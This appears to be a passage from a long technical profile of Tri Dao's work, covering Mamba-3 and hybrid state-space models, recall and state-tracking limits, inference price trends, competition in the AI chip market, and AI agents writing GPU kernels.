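Simran Arora and colleagues in Dao's old Stanford group measured this problem in *Zoology*, published the same month as Mamba. They traced 82 percent of the perplexity gap between transformers and models like H3 and Hyena to recall, such as completing a phrase that had appeared earlier in the text. An attention model with 70 million parameters was better at recall than a gated-convolution model with 1.4 billion.

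Those models lacked Mamba's selectivity, but in early 2024 Samy Jelassi and colleagues made a more general argument in *Repeat After Me*. A state of b bits can take only 2^b values, so it can't distinguish more texts than that, and a model that relies on it can't copy every text beyond a certain length. The paper also proved that a two-layer transformer can copy exponentially long texts. In its experiments, pretrained transformers were much better than SSMs at copying text and looking up information in it.

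The limit on bits is surprisingly high. In a Mamba-2 layer with 64 heads, each with a state of 64 × 128 numbers, the state takes up 2 MB at 4 bytes per number. That is about as much as one layer's KV cache after 512 tokens in the earlier example, and its 17 million bits are enough in principle to encode nearly a million tokens. How the layer stores information is probably a tighter constraint. Each head adds up products of keys and values, and a query retrieves one value cleanly only if that value's key is at right angles to all the others. With 128 numbers per key, a head can have at most 128 such keys.

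Dao and Gu's own team has published some of the clearest evidence of the weakness. ICLR accepted their latest version in 2026, and in that paper Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, tested models with 1.5 billion parameters on texts of up to 2,048 tokens. Their hybrid model has one attention layer for every five Mamba-3 layers. The scores are percentages:

| Task | Transformer | Mamba-2 | Mamba-3 | Mamba-3 hybrid |
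|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting facts from web pages (SWDE) | 48.9 | 30.7 | 28.5 | 58.5 |
| Extracting facts from regulatory documents (FDA) | 58.4 | 23.7 | 23.4 | 65.9 |
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 46.6 | 39.1 | 40.1 | 47.0 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 67.5 | 64.3 | 64.5 | 64.8 |

Without attention, Mamba-3 is hardly better than Mamba-2 at these tasks and gets less than half the transformer's score on the FDA documents. A hybrid with a few attention layers beats the transformer on three of the four tasks. Nobody yet understands well how the two kinds of layer work together. When the team added a normalisation step to the hybrid, its score at finding a hidden phrase in texts twice as long as those in training rose from 36 to 100 percent, but its FDA score fell from 65.9 to 52.4.

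Log-linear attention, which Han Guo, Dao and colleagues introduced in 2025, lets the state grow slowly instead. It divides the text into stretches, short for recent tokens and longer further back, and keeps a summary of each. The number of summaries grows with the logarithm of the text's length, so a million tokens need only about 20. Guo's team built log-linear versions of Mamba-2 and of Gated DeltaNet, a rival fixed-state design, and both compared well with the originals. But the large models released since then have mostly used ordinary attention layers for recall.

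### State tracking and Mamba-3

The third criticism is that SSMs like Mamba can't solve certain problems that involve updating a situation step by step, which Merrill and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*. The standard example is tracking which object ends up where after a long series of swaps. Following chess moves in some notations and working out what a program does are similar problems. Although SSMs keep a running state, Merrill and colleagues found that they have much the same limits as transformers.

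Mamba-2 can't even learn parity, which means saying whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Its A_t is always between 0 and 1, so it can shrink the old state but never flip it. Mamba-3 uses complex numbers, which can also rotate the state. If each 1 turns the state by 180 degrees and each 0 leaves it alone, the final direction gives the answer. Lahoti and colleagues trained models on short strings and tested them on longer ones, with scores scaled so that guessing gives about zero:

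| Task | Mamba-2 | Mamba-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 0.9 | 100.0 |
| Modular arithmetic without brackets | 47.8 | 98.5 |
| Modular arithmetic with brackets | 0.9 | 87.8 |

A version of Gated DeltaNet did slightly better on both kinds of arithmetic. The Mamba-3 team also claims to have solved only the easier state-tracking problems, not the swaps in Merrill's proof. So the team has answered part of the criticism.

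Mamba-3 makes two other changes. The first is to the discretisation, the formula that turns an equation for continuous signals into one for separate tokens. Earlier versions added only the current token's input to the state, while Mamba-3 adds a learned mixture of the current and previous inputs:

h_t = α_t h_(t−1) + β_t B_(t−1) x_(t−1) + γ_t B_t x_t

Together with some learned constants, this reduced perplexity from 16.68 to 15.72 in a 440-million-parameter model. It also made the short convolution in earlier Mamba models unnecessary.

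The other change is for decoding, when Mamba does only about 2.5 operations for each byte it moves. An H100 could do nearly 300 in the same time. The multi-input, multi-output version of Mamba-3 makes four updates to the state at once instead of one, so it does up to four times the arithmetic on a state of the same size. Decoding takes about as long as with Mamba-2, though training kernels can be twice as slow. After training on 100 billion tokens, the 1.5-billion-parameter models had these average scores on standard language tests:

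| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 55.4% |
| Mamba-2 | 55.7% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 55.8% |
| Mamba-3 | 56.4% |
| Mamba-3, multi-input version | 57.6% |

These are small gains in small models, and the speed advantage is much larger. The team ran 128 prompts of 16,384 tokens each on an H100 and generated equally long replies. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters took 977 seconds, and the larger Mamba-3 took 141. With 512 tokens there was almost no difference. The transformer read the long prompts faster, in 12 seconds compared with 16 for Mamba-3, so Mamba-3's whole advantage came from generating the replies.

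### Hybrids in late 2026

Dao has also worked on building hybrids without training them from scratch. In *The Mamba in the Llama*, a 2024 paper, he, Junxiong Wang, Alexander Rush and others converted Llama models by replacing most of the attention layers with Mamba layers. Because of the correspondence between attention and Mamba, they could start the new layers from the old query, key and value weights, then train the hybrid to imitate the original. A hybrid that kept a quarter of the attention layers did about as well as the original in chat tests. Their 2025 model, M1, applied the idea to reasoning, where a model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. M1 matched DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models of similar size on competition mathematics and generated text about three times as fast as a transformer of its size.

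In *Mamba-3 Part 1*, a post on Dao's website, the Mamba-3 team predicts that language models will mostly use fixed-state layers together with attention. Several large open models already do. *ReplaySSM*, a June 2026 post on the same site, names Nvidia's Nemotron 3, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Moonshot's Kimi Linear. The larger ones it tests are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token:

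| Model | Parameters (used per token) | Fixed-state layers | Per attention layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super | 120 billion (12 billion) | Mamba-2 | 5 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion (55 billion) | Mamba-2 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5 | 122 billion (10 billion) | Gated DeltaNet | 3 |

Nvidia's use of Mamba-2 is good evidence that a design can overcome the hardware lottery if its designers fit it to the chips. Alibaba's choice of Gated DeltaNet suggests that the general idea behind Mamba has done better than Mamba itself. Gated DeltaNet comes from a different line of research. Before it stores a new value under a key, it subtracts what the state already returns for that key, whereas Mamba-2 can only let old contents fade.

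The software lottery Dao describes is still visible in these models. When Nemotron 3 Super handles 256 requests at a time, its fixed-state layers take more time than any other part of the model up to 100,000 tokens of context. This is partly because there are more of them, but *ReplaySSM* also attributes it to the greater effort engineers have put into attention kernels, much of which was Dao's own.

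For each new token, an ordinary SSM kernel reads the state from HBM, updates it and writes it back. ReplaySSM leaves the old state unchanged and stores the latest inputs in a small buffer (8 tokens for Nemotron 3 and 16 for Qwen3.5). It computes each output from the old state and the buffer, and rewrites the state only when the buffer is nearly full. This cuts memory traffic by almost half on most steps and changes the results only through rounding. Whole models decode up to 1.48 times faster.

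The buffer helps even more with speculative decoding, in which a fast draft model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them together. A transformer can drop a rejected token from its cache, but an SSM has already blended the token into its state. The widely used serving program vLLM therefore saves a copy of the state for every drafted token, and on busy servers the copying makes speculative decoding slower than ordinary decoding. ReplaySSM only has to delete the rejected tokens' entries from the buffer. With it, speculative decoding is 1.87 to 1.96 times as fast as ordinary decoding.

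Rush also has a bet with Jonathan Frankle, who was chief scientist of MosaicML when they made it. Frankle wins if a "transformer-like" model still holds the best results on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. With less than four weeks left, he looks likely to win. Even the most successful alternatives keep some attention, and no model without it is known to lead the field. The result could still be disputed, because the companies with the strongest models don't publish their full designs, and it isn't obvious whether a model with five Mamba layers for every attention layer is "transformer-like".

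## His forecasts on inference costs, chips and AI-written GPU code

Dao (2025), in *DSL for GPU Kernels & Automatic Kernel Authoring with LLMs*, a talk at the Hot Chips conference that August, put AI progress into one equation:

intelligence per dollar = intelligence per FLOP × FLOPs per dollar

Intelligence per dollar equals intelligence per FLOP times FLOPs per dollar. Better algorithms and data raise the first factor, and better use of hardware raises the second. The equation is true by definition, but it separates two kinds of progress that are easy to confuse.

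Suppose an H100 rents for $2 an hour. Its maximum speed is 989 TFLOP/s, and FlashAttention-2 reached about 35 percent of that, or 0.62 quintillion attention operations per dollar. With FlashAttention-3, Shah and colleagues reached up to 75 percent, or 1.3 quintillion. The model's answers stay the same, so the attention part of the work delivers about 2.1 times as much intelligence per dollar, entirely because each dollar buys more FLOPs. If better training data also let a smaller model give equally good answers with half the arithmetic, intelligence per FLOP would double and the total gain would be 4.3 times.

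Improving one factor sometimes worsens the other. The first FlashAttention did slightly more arithmetic than standard attention and so got slightly less out of each FLOP, but it got far more out of each dollar.

### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers usually estimate progress in intelligence per FLOP from training compute. If a new method reaches the same capability with a tenth of the compute, they count a tenfold gain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

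In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed well-known improvements from small models one at a time to find the sources of algorithmic progress. Together, the improvements made a modern transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, an earlier recurrent design. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7 times, which is too high because some improvements overlap.

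They then trained both designs at a range of sizes, and the transformer's advantage grew with compute, from 7.9 times at a low level of performance to 29 times at a higher one. Extending that trend to a typical large training run of 2023 gives a factor of 352 for the switch to transformers. A better balance between model size and amount of data contributes another factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6, for a combined gain of about 3,360 times.

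This is a long extrapolation from models with fewer than 30 million parameters. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) overstates the evidence by treating the dependence on scale as conclusively shown. Ho and colleagues had looked for a similar effect in their own data and found it negligible. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, one of the researchers behind the 22,000 figure finds the new result suggestive but objects to extrapolating over five orders of magnitude.

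| Source | Estimated gain in training efficiency |
|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 22,000 times, 2012–2023 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 3,360 times, 2012–2023 |
| Epoch AI | 10 times a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50 |

The Epoch AI estimate includes the effect of better data, which may account for much of the gain. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han compared changes in model design from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 with changes in public datasets over roughly the same years, and found that the dataset changes mattered more.

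All these numbers measure intelligence per FLOP, so they leave out most of what Dao is known for. Gundlach and colleagues name FlashAttention as an advance that saves time and energy without changing the number of FLOPs.

Cheaper FLOPs could still speed up algorithmic progress if good algorithms pay off only at scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme version of this idea, in which capability C depends on algorithm quality A and training compute T:

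C = min(A, T) × T

If A is 100 and T is 10, capability is 100, and better algorithms add nothing. Doubling T to 20 raises capability to 400. In that case, a lab whose kernels run twice as fast gets twice the compute for its money and more use out of the algorithms it already has.

### What happened to inference prices

On the *Unsupervised Learning* podcast in September 2025, Dao said that inference had become about 100 times cheaper and could become another ten times cheaper. The 100 was, if anything, too low. Epoch AI tracked the cheapest model that could match a given score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, or GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Prices are per million tokens:

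| Score to match | Early price | Later price | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 on MMLU | $20 (Nov 2022) | $0.07 (Oct 2024) | 290 times |
| GPT-4 on MMLU | $37.50 (Mar 2023) | $0.18 (Feb 2025) | 210 times |
| GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond | $37.50 (Mar 2023) | $0.12 (Dec 2024) | 310 times |

Faster kernels probably explain only a small part of this. The 7-cent model is Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, which has only 8 billion parameters, so customers mostly benefited from small models becoming good enough to replace large ones. Prices of openly licensed models fell much less than prices overall, according to *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, and competition from cheap open models may also have pushed the owners of closed ones to cut their margins.

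A low price per token also doesn't guarantee a low bill. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues point out that much of the progress on hard benchmarks came from using more expensive models. They cite a study that found that the cost of a correct answer fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on the MATH 500 test, but by a factor of only 3.23 a year on the harder AIME 2024 problems.

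Whether the next tenfold fall has arrived depends on what one measures. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds that prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. Backlist's *Enterprise token prices fell from about $10 to $2.50 per million* (2026) passes on data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, on the average price firms pay. At a constant rate, a tenfold fall would take:

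| Measure | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|
| Mid-tier models (Du) | 5.1 years |
| Economy models (Du) | 3.7 years |
| Average price firms pay (Ramp) | 1.7 years |
| Fixed benchmark score, slowest case (Epoch AI) | 1.0 years |

Models within a tier keep improving, so their prices fall more slowly than the price of a fixed level of quality. Getting what a model could do in September 2025 may already cost a tenth of what it did then. Epoch AI's price data can't confirm this because they end in early 2025.

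Newer models also need fewer tokens. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's results, compares two OpenAI models on the same university-level maths problems. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million tokens to get about 27 percent right. In December, GPT-5.2 matched that score with 5 million. Token use therefore fell nearly ninefold in eight months, though a newer model may cost more per token.

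### Getting more work out of each byte

In his own work on inference, Dao mostly tries to reduce how much memory a model reads for each token. With ordinary attention, decoding does about one operation for each byte of KV cache it loads, far too few to keep an H100 busy. Many models now use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (Zadouri, Strauss and Dao, 2025) introduces grouped-tied attention, which goes further by using a single stored vector as both key and value.

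Keys must also encode a token's position, which most models do by rotating the key. Rotating the shared vector made the model worse, so only half of each key comes from that vector. The other half comes from a small rotated vector that all the heads share.

The model in the earlier cache example, with 32 layers and 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers each, needs 131,072 bytes per token. With tied keys and values, it needs

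32 × (8 × 128 × 2 + 64 × 2) = 69,632 bytes.

The cache for 100,000 tokens shrinks from 13 GB to 7 GB, and an A100 can read it in 4.6 milliseconds instead of 8.7.

The team's other design, grouped latent attention, is a response to DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention. DeepSeek's method compresses the keys and values of all heads into one vector per token. That saves a lot of memory on one GPU. But when several GPUs split the attention heads between them, each GPU needs the whole vector, so the cache per GPU doesn't shrink. Grouped latent attention uses two or more smaller vectors, each serving its own group of heads, and the GPUs can divide them up. For models with 1.5 billion parameters, the results were as follows, with the cache in bytes per token for each layer:

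| Method | Perplexity | Average accuracy | Cache, one GPU | Cache per GPU, two GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped-query | 10.20 | 60.2% | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| Grouped-tied | 10.13 | 60.2% | 1,152 | 640 |
| DeepSeek's latent attention | 10.26 | 59.1% | 1,152 | 1,152 |
| Grouped latent | 10.22 | 60.0% | 1,152 | 640 |

The differences in quality are too small to mean much, but saving memory didn't visibly reduce quality. The team's kernel for grouped latent attention was about 20 percent faster than DeepSeek's in ordinary decoding and more than twice as fast when the model checked two tokens at once, as in speculative decoding. In a test with a 236-billion-parameter model on eight H100s, it served 64 simultaneous requests with up to twice the throughput. The team measured quality only in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, so it isn't certain to hold at the size where speed matters most.

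Dao co-authored two other projects that reduce memory traffic. Deja Vu (2023) predicts which attention heads and neurons matter for the current token and skips the rest. BitDelta (2024) helps companies serve many customised versions of one model. It stores the base model once and reduces each version's difference from it to one bit per weight, plus a scaling factor for each matrix.

### Whether Nvidia loses its lead

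Dao told *Unsupervised Learning* that Nvidia had roughly 90 percent of the market for AI chips and that he expected several suppliers to share it within two to three years. The two-year mark is September 2027.

Large orders for other chips followed quickly. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to use 6 gigawatts' worth of AMD's GPUs, and Anthropic announced plans to use up to a million of Google's TPUs. In January 2026, OpenAI made a deal with Cerebras, which builds chips the size of a whole silicon wafer. These commitments were spread over several years, so they are weak evidence of how many chips were running by a given date. Groq, which designs chips for fast inference, fits the forecast less well because its technology strengthened Nvidia, the market leader, which licensed it and hired Groq's founder in December 2025.

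Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue doubled from a year earlier to $115.8 billion. About 93 percent of that came from data centres.

Dao may still have been right, because revenue can double while market share falls. If Nvidia sells $90 billion of chips in a $100 billion market and later $180 billion in a $240 billion market, its share drops from 90 to 75 percent. Google also uses many of its TPUs itself, and those don't count as chip sales. More than half of Nvidia's revenue that quarter was profit, so its share of spending probably overstates its share of computing power. A better test would compare how much computing each company's chips do, but the companies don't publish those figures.

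There are also technical reasons to expect a mixed market. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, considers one user talking to a large open model, GLM-5, on a server with eight B200s. The server can read 64 TB of memory a second and must read about 21 GB per token, so the limit should be around 3,000 tokens a second. Real systems are far slower because starting and synchronising many separate kernels takes time. Cerebras's chips avoid HBM and are much faster for a single user, but according to Stratechery's *The Inference Shift*, they lose this advantage when the model or its KV cache outgrows the on-chip memory.

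A lab's model design can also tie it to one kind of chip. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, argues in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* that DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts models run poorly on TPUs because DeepSeek designed them for Nvidia's Hopper chips. He thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic are leaning towards different hardware because their models are designed differently. If he is right, the market could split by lab and by task, with Nvidia still the largest supplier.

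### AI-written kernels

Dao's Hot Chips talk was partly about who will write GPU code. His slides compared three ways of doing it, with speed as a share of the best achievable:

| Tool | Memory-bound kernels | Compute-bound kernels | Time to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's compiler | about 90% | 70–80% | hours to days |
| Triton | about 90% | 80–90% | days to weeks |
| CuTe-DSL | 100% | 100% | weeks to months |

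The last 10 or 20 percent takes weeks or months to learn, so automating it would be valuable. But Dao rated language models' code as fast and correct only for simple kernels, such as ones that apply a function to each number or add up a row. He rated it "incorrect" for medium and advanced memory-bound kernels, and for anything that needed tensor cores. He thought models would need expert-written examples, tools and better abstractions to improve, and he listed the right abstraction as an open problem.

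That assessment was out of date within nine months. In a contest at the MLSys conference in May 2026, teams used AI to write kernels for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* (Kamahori, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes entries that won prizes in three categories, out of 245 submissions. Coding agents running Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 wrote all the code in these entries. One of them, a kernel for Gated DeltaNet, the fixed-state design in Qwen3.5, took first place among entries in which the agent also chose the strategy.

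The agents wrote a correct version in Triton, translated it into CUDA, then repeatedly measured it with Nvidia's profiler and changed whatever was slow. This supports Dao's point about tools. Since everyone in the contest used AI, the result doesn't show that agents can beat the best human engineers.

Dao's call for better abstractions has fared worse. By August 2026 Sul and Dao's former adviser, Ré, were predicting in *Retire the Abstractions* that languages for writing GPU kernels would become unnecessary, probably within a year. Their argument rests on megakernels, which run a model's entire forward pass as one kernel and so avoid the delays that SemiAnalysis describes. Hazy Research's *Look Ma, No Bubbles! Designing a Low-Latency Megakernel for Llama-1B* (2025) explains why megakernels are hard to write. A GPU normally synchronises its work between kernels, so inside a megakernel the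 programmer has to synchronise the work by hand and stop different operations from competing for the same SRAM.

In 2025, the group wrote a layer of abstraction to manage this and still spent a couple of months fixing deadlocks and race conditions. In 2026, they used agents to build a megakernel for a mixture-of-experts model without such a layer, giving the agents the abstraction as rough instructions in the prompt instead.

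Sul and Ré admit weaknesses in their case. They still had to tell the agents which instructions to use and how to divide the work between warps, and no agent could write a megakernel in one attempt. They are also experts who knew what correct output should look like. If ten teams write custom kernels instead of sharing a library, each has its own bugs and no other team is testing its code. A team without Sul and Ré's expertise is probably still safer using a well-tested language like CuTe-DSL.

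Together AI has since turned the idea into a product, the Together Compiler. According to the company's *Last year we built megakernels. This year we deleted them* (November 2026), the compiler uses agents to rewrite and fuse a model's kernels. With it, the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 generated 2,118 tokens a second on a B200, 28 percent more than the 1,649 it generated with the hand-written megakernel. This is the most direct comparison with human experts, but it comes from the company selling the compiler. It also uses a very small model, for which the delays between kernels take an unusually large share of the time.

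### Expert-level AI

In his slides, Dao linked expert-level work to expert-level data, at least for kernels, and he named finding good data as the main challenge. One public collection had 18,000 pairs of PyTorch and Triton programs, but few experts write the kind of code he wanted models to learn. Agents have since become much better at writing it. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish their training data, so it is hard to know whether better examples were the reason.

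He doesn't seem to think expert-level AI depends on one architecture. He told Imbue that there were "many paths to a high-performing language model" and that people follow the transformer path because it is proven. On this view, a design like Mamba matters mainly because it could match a transformer's ability for less money.

On *Unsupervised Learning* in September 2025, he estimated that AI made him about 1.5 times as productive. The agents that won the MLSys contest did not exist yet, so the estimate is a poor guide to what they can do for him now.

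Four months later, Tim Dettmers of Carnegie Mellon and Dan Fu, who worked with Dao on H3 and now runs Together AI's kernel team, debated how far computing can take AI. In The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling* (2026), Dettmers argued that progress will run into physical limits, above all on moving data, and that GPUs won't get meaningfully better. Fu replied that current software wastes much of what existing chips can do. He also said that agents had crossed a threshold even in writing GPU kernels, which he called the "final boss". Dettmers was just as keen on agents and warned that people who don't use them will be left behind.

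Fu has good evidence for the waste. Cohere (2026) reports a megakernel that runs at 62 percent of the hardware's limit when serving one user, 1.58 times as fast as vLLM, which puts vLLM at 39 percent. But software can recover this loss only once, and FlashAttention-4 already reaches 71 percent of the chip's maximum, so perfect code could make FlashAttention-4 at most 1.4 times as fast.

Dettmers is right that memory is the harder limit. Zadouri, Strauss and Dao cite estimates that chips' arithmetic speed triples every two years while memory bandwidth grows only 1.6 times. They propose changing the model so that it does more computation on each byte it loads from memory, which neither faster arithmetic nor better kernels can achieve alone.

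Dao doesn't appear to have commented publicly on AI safety or the risks of advanced AI, except to express concern about a few companies holding too much power.
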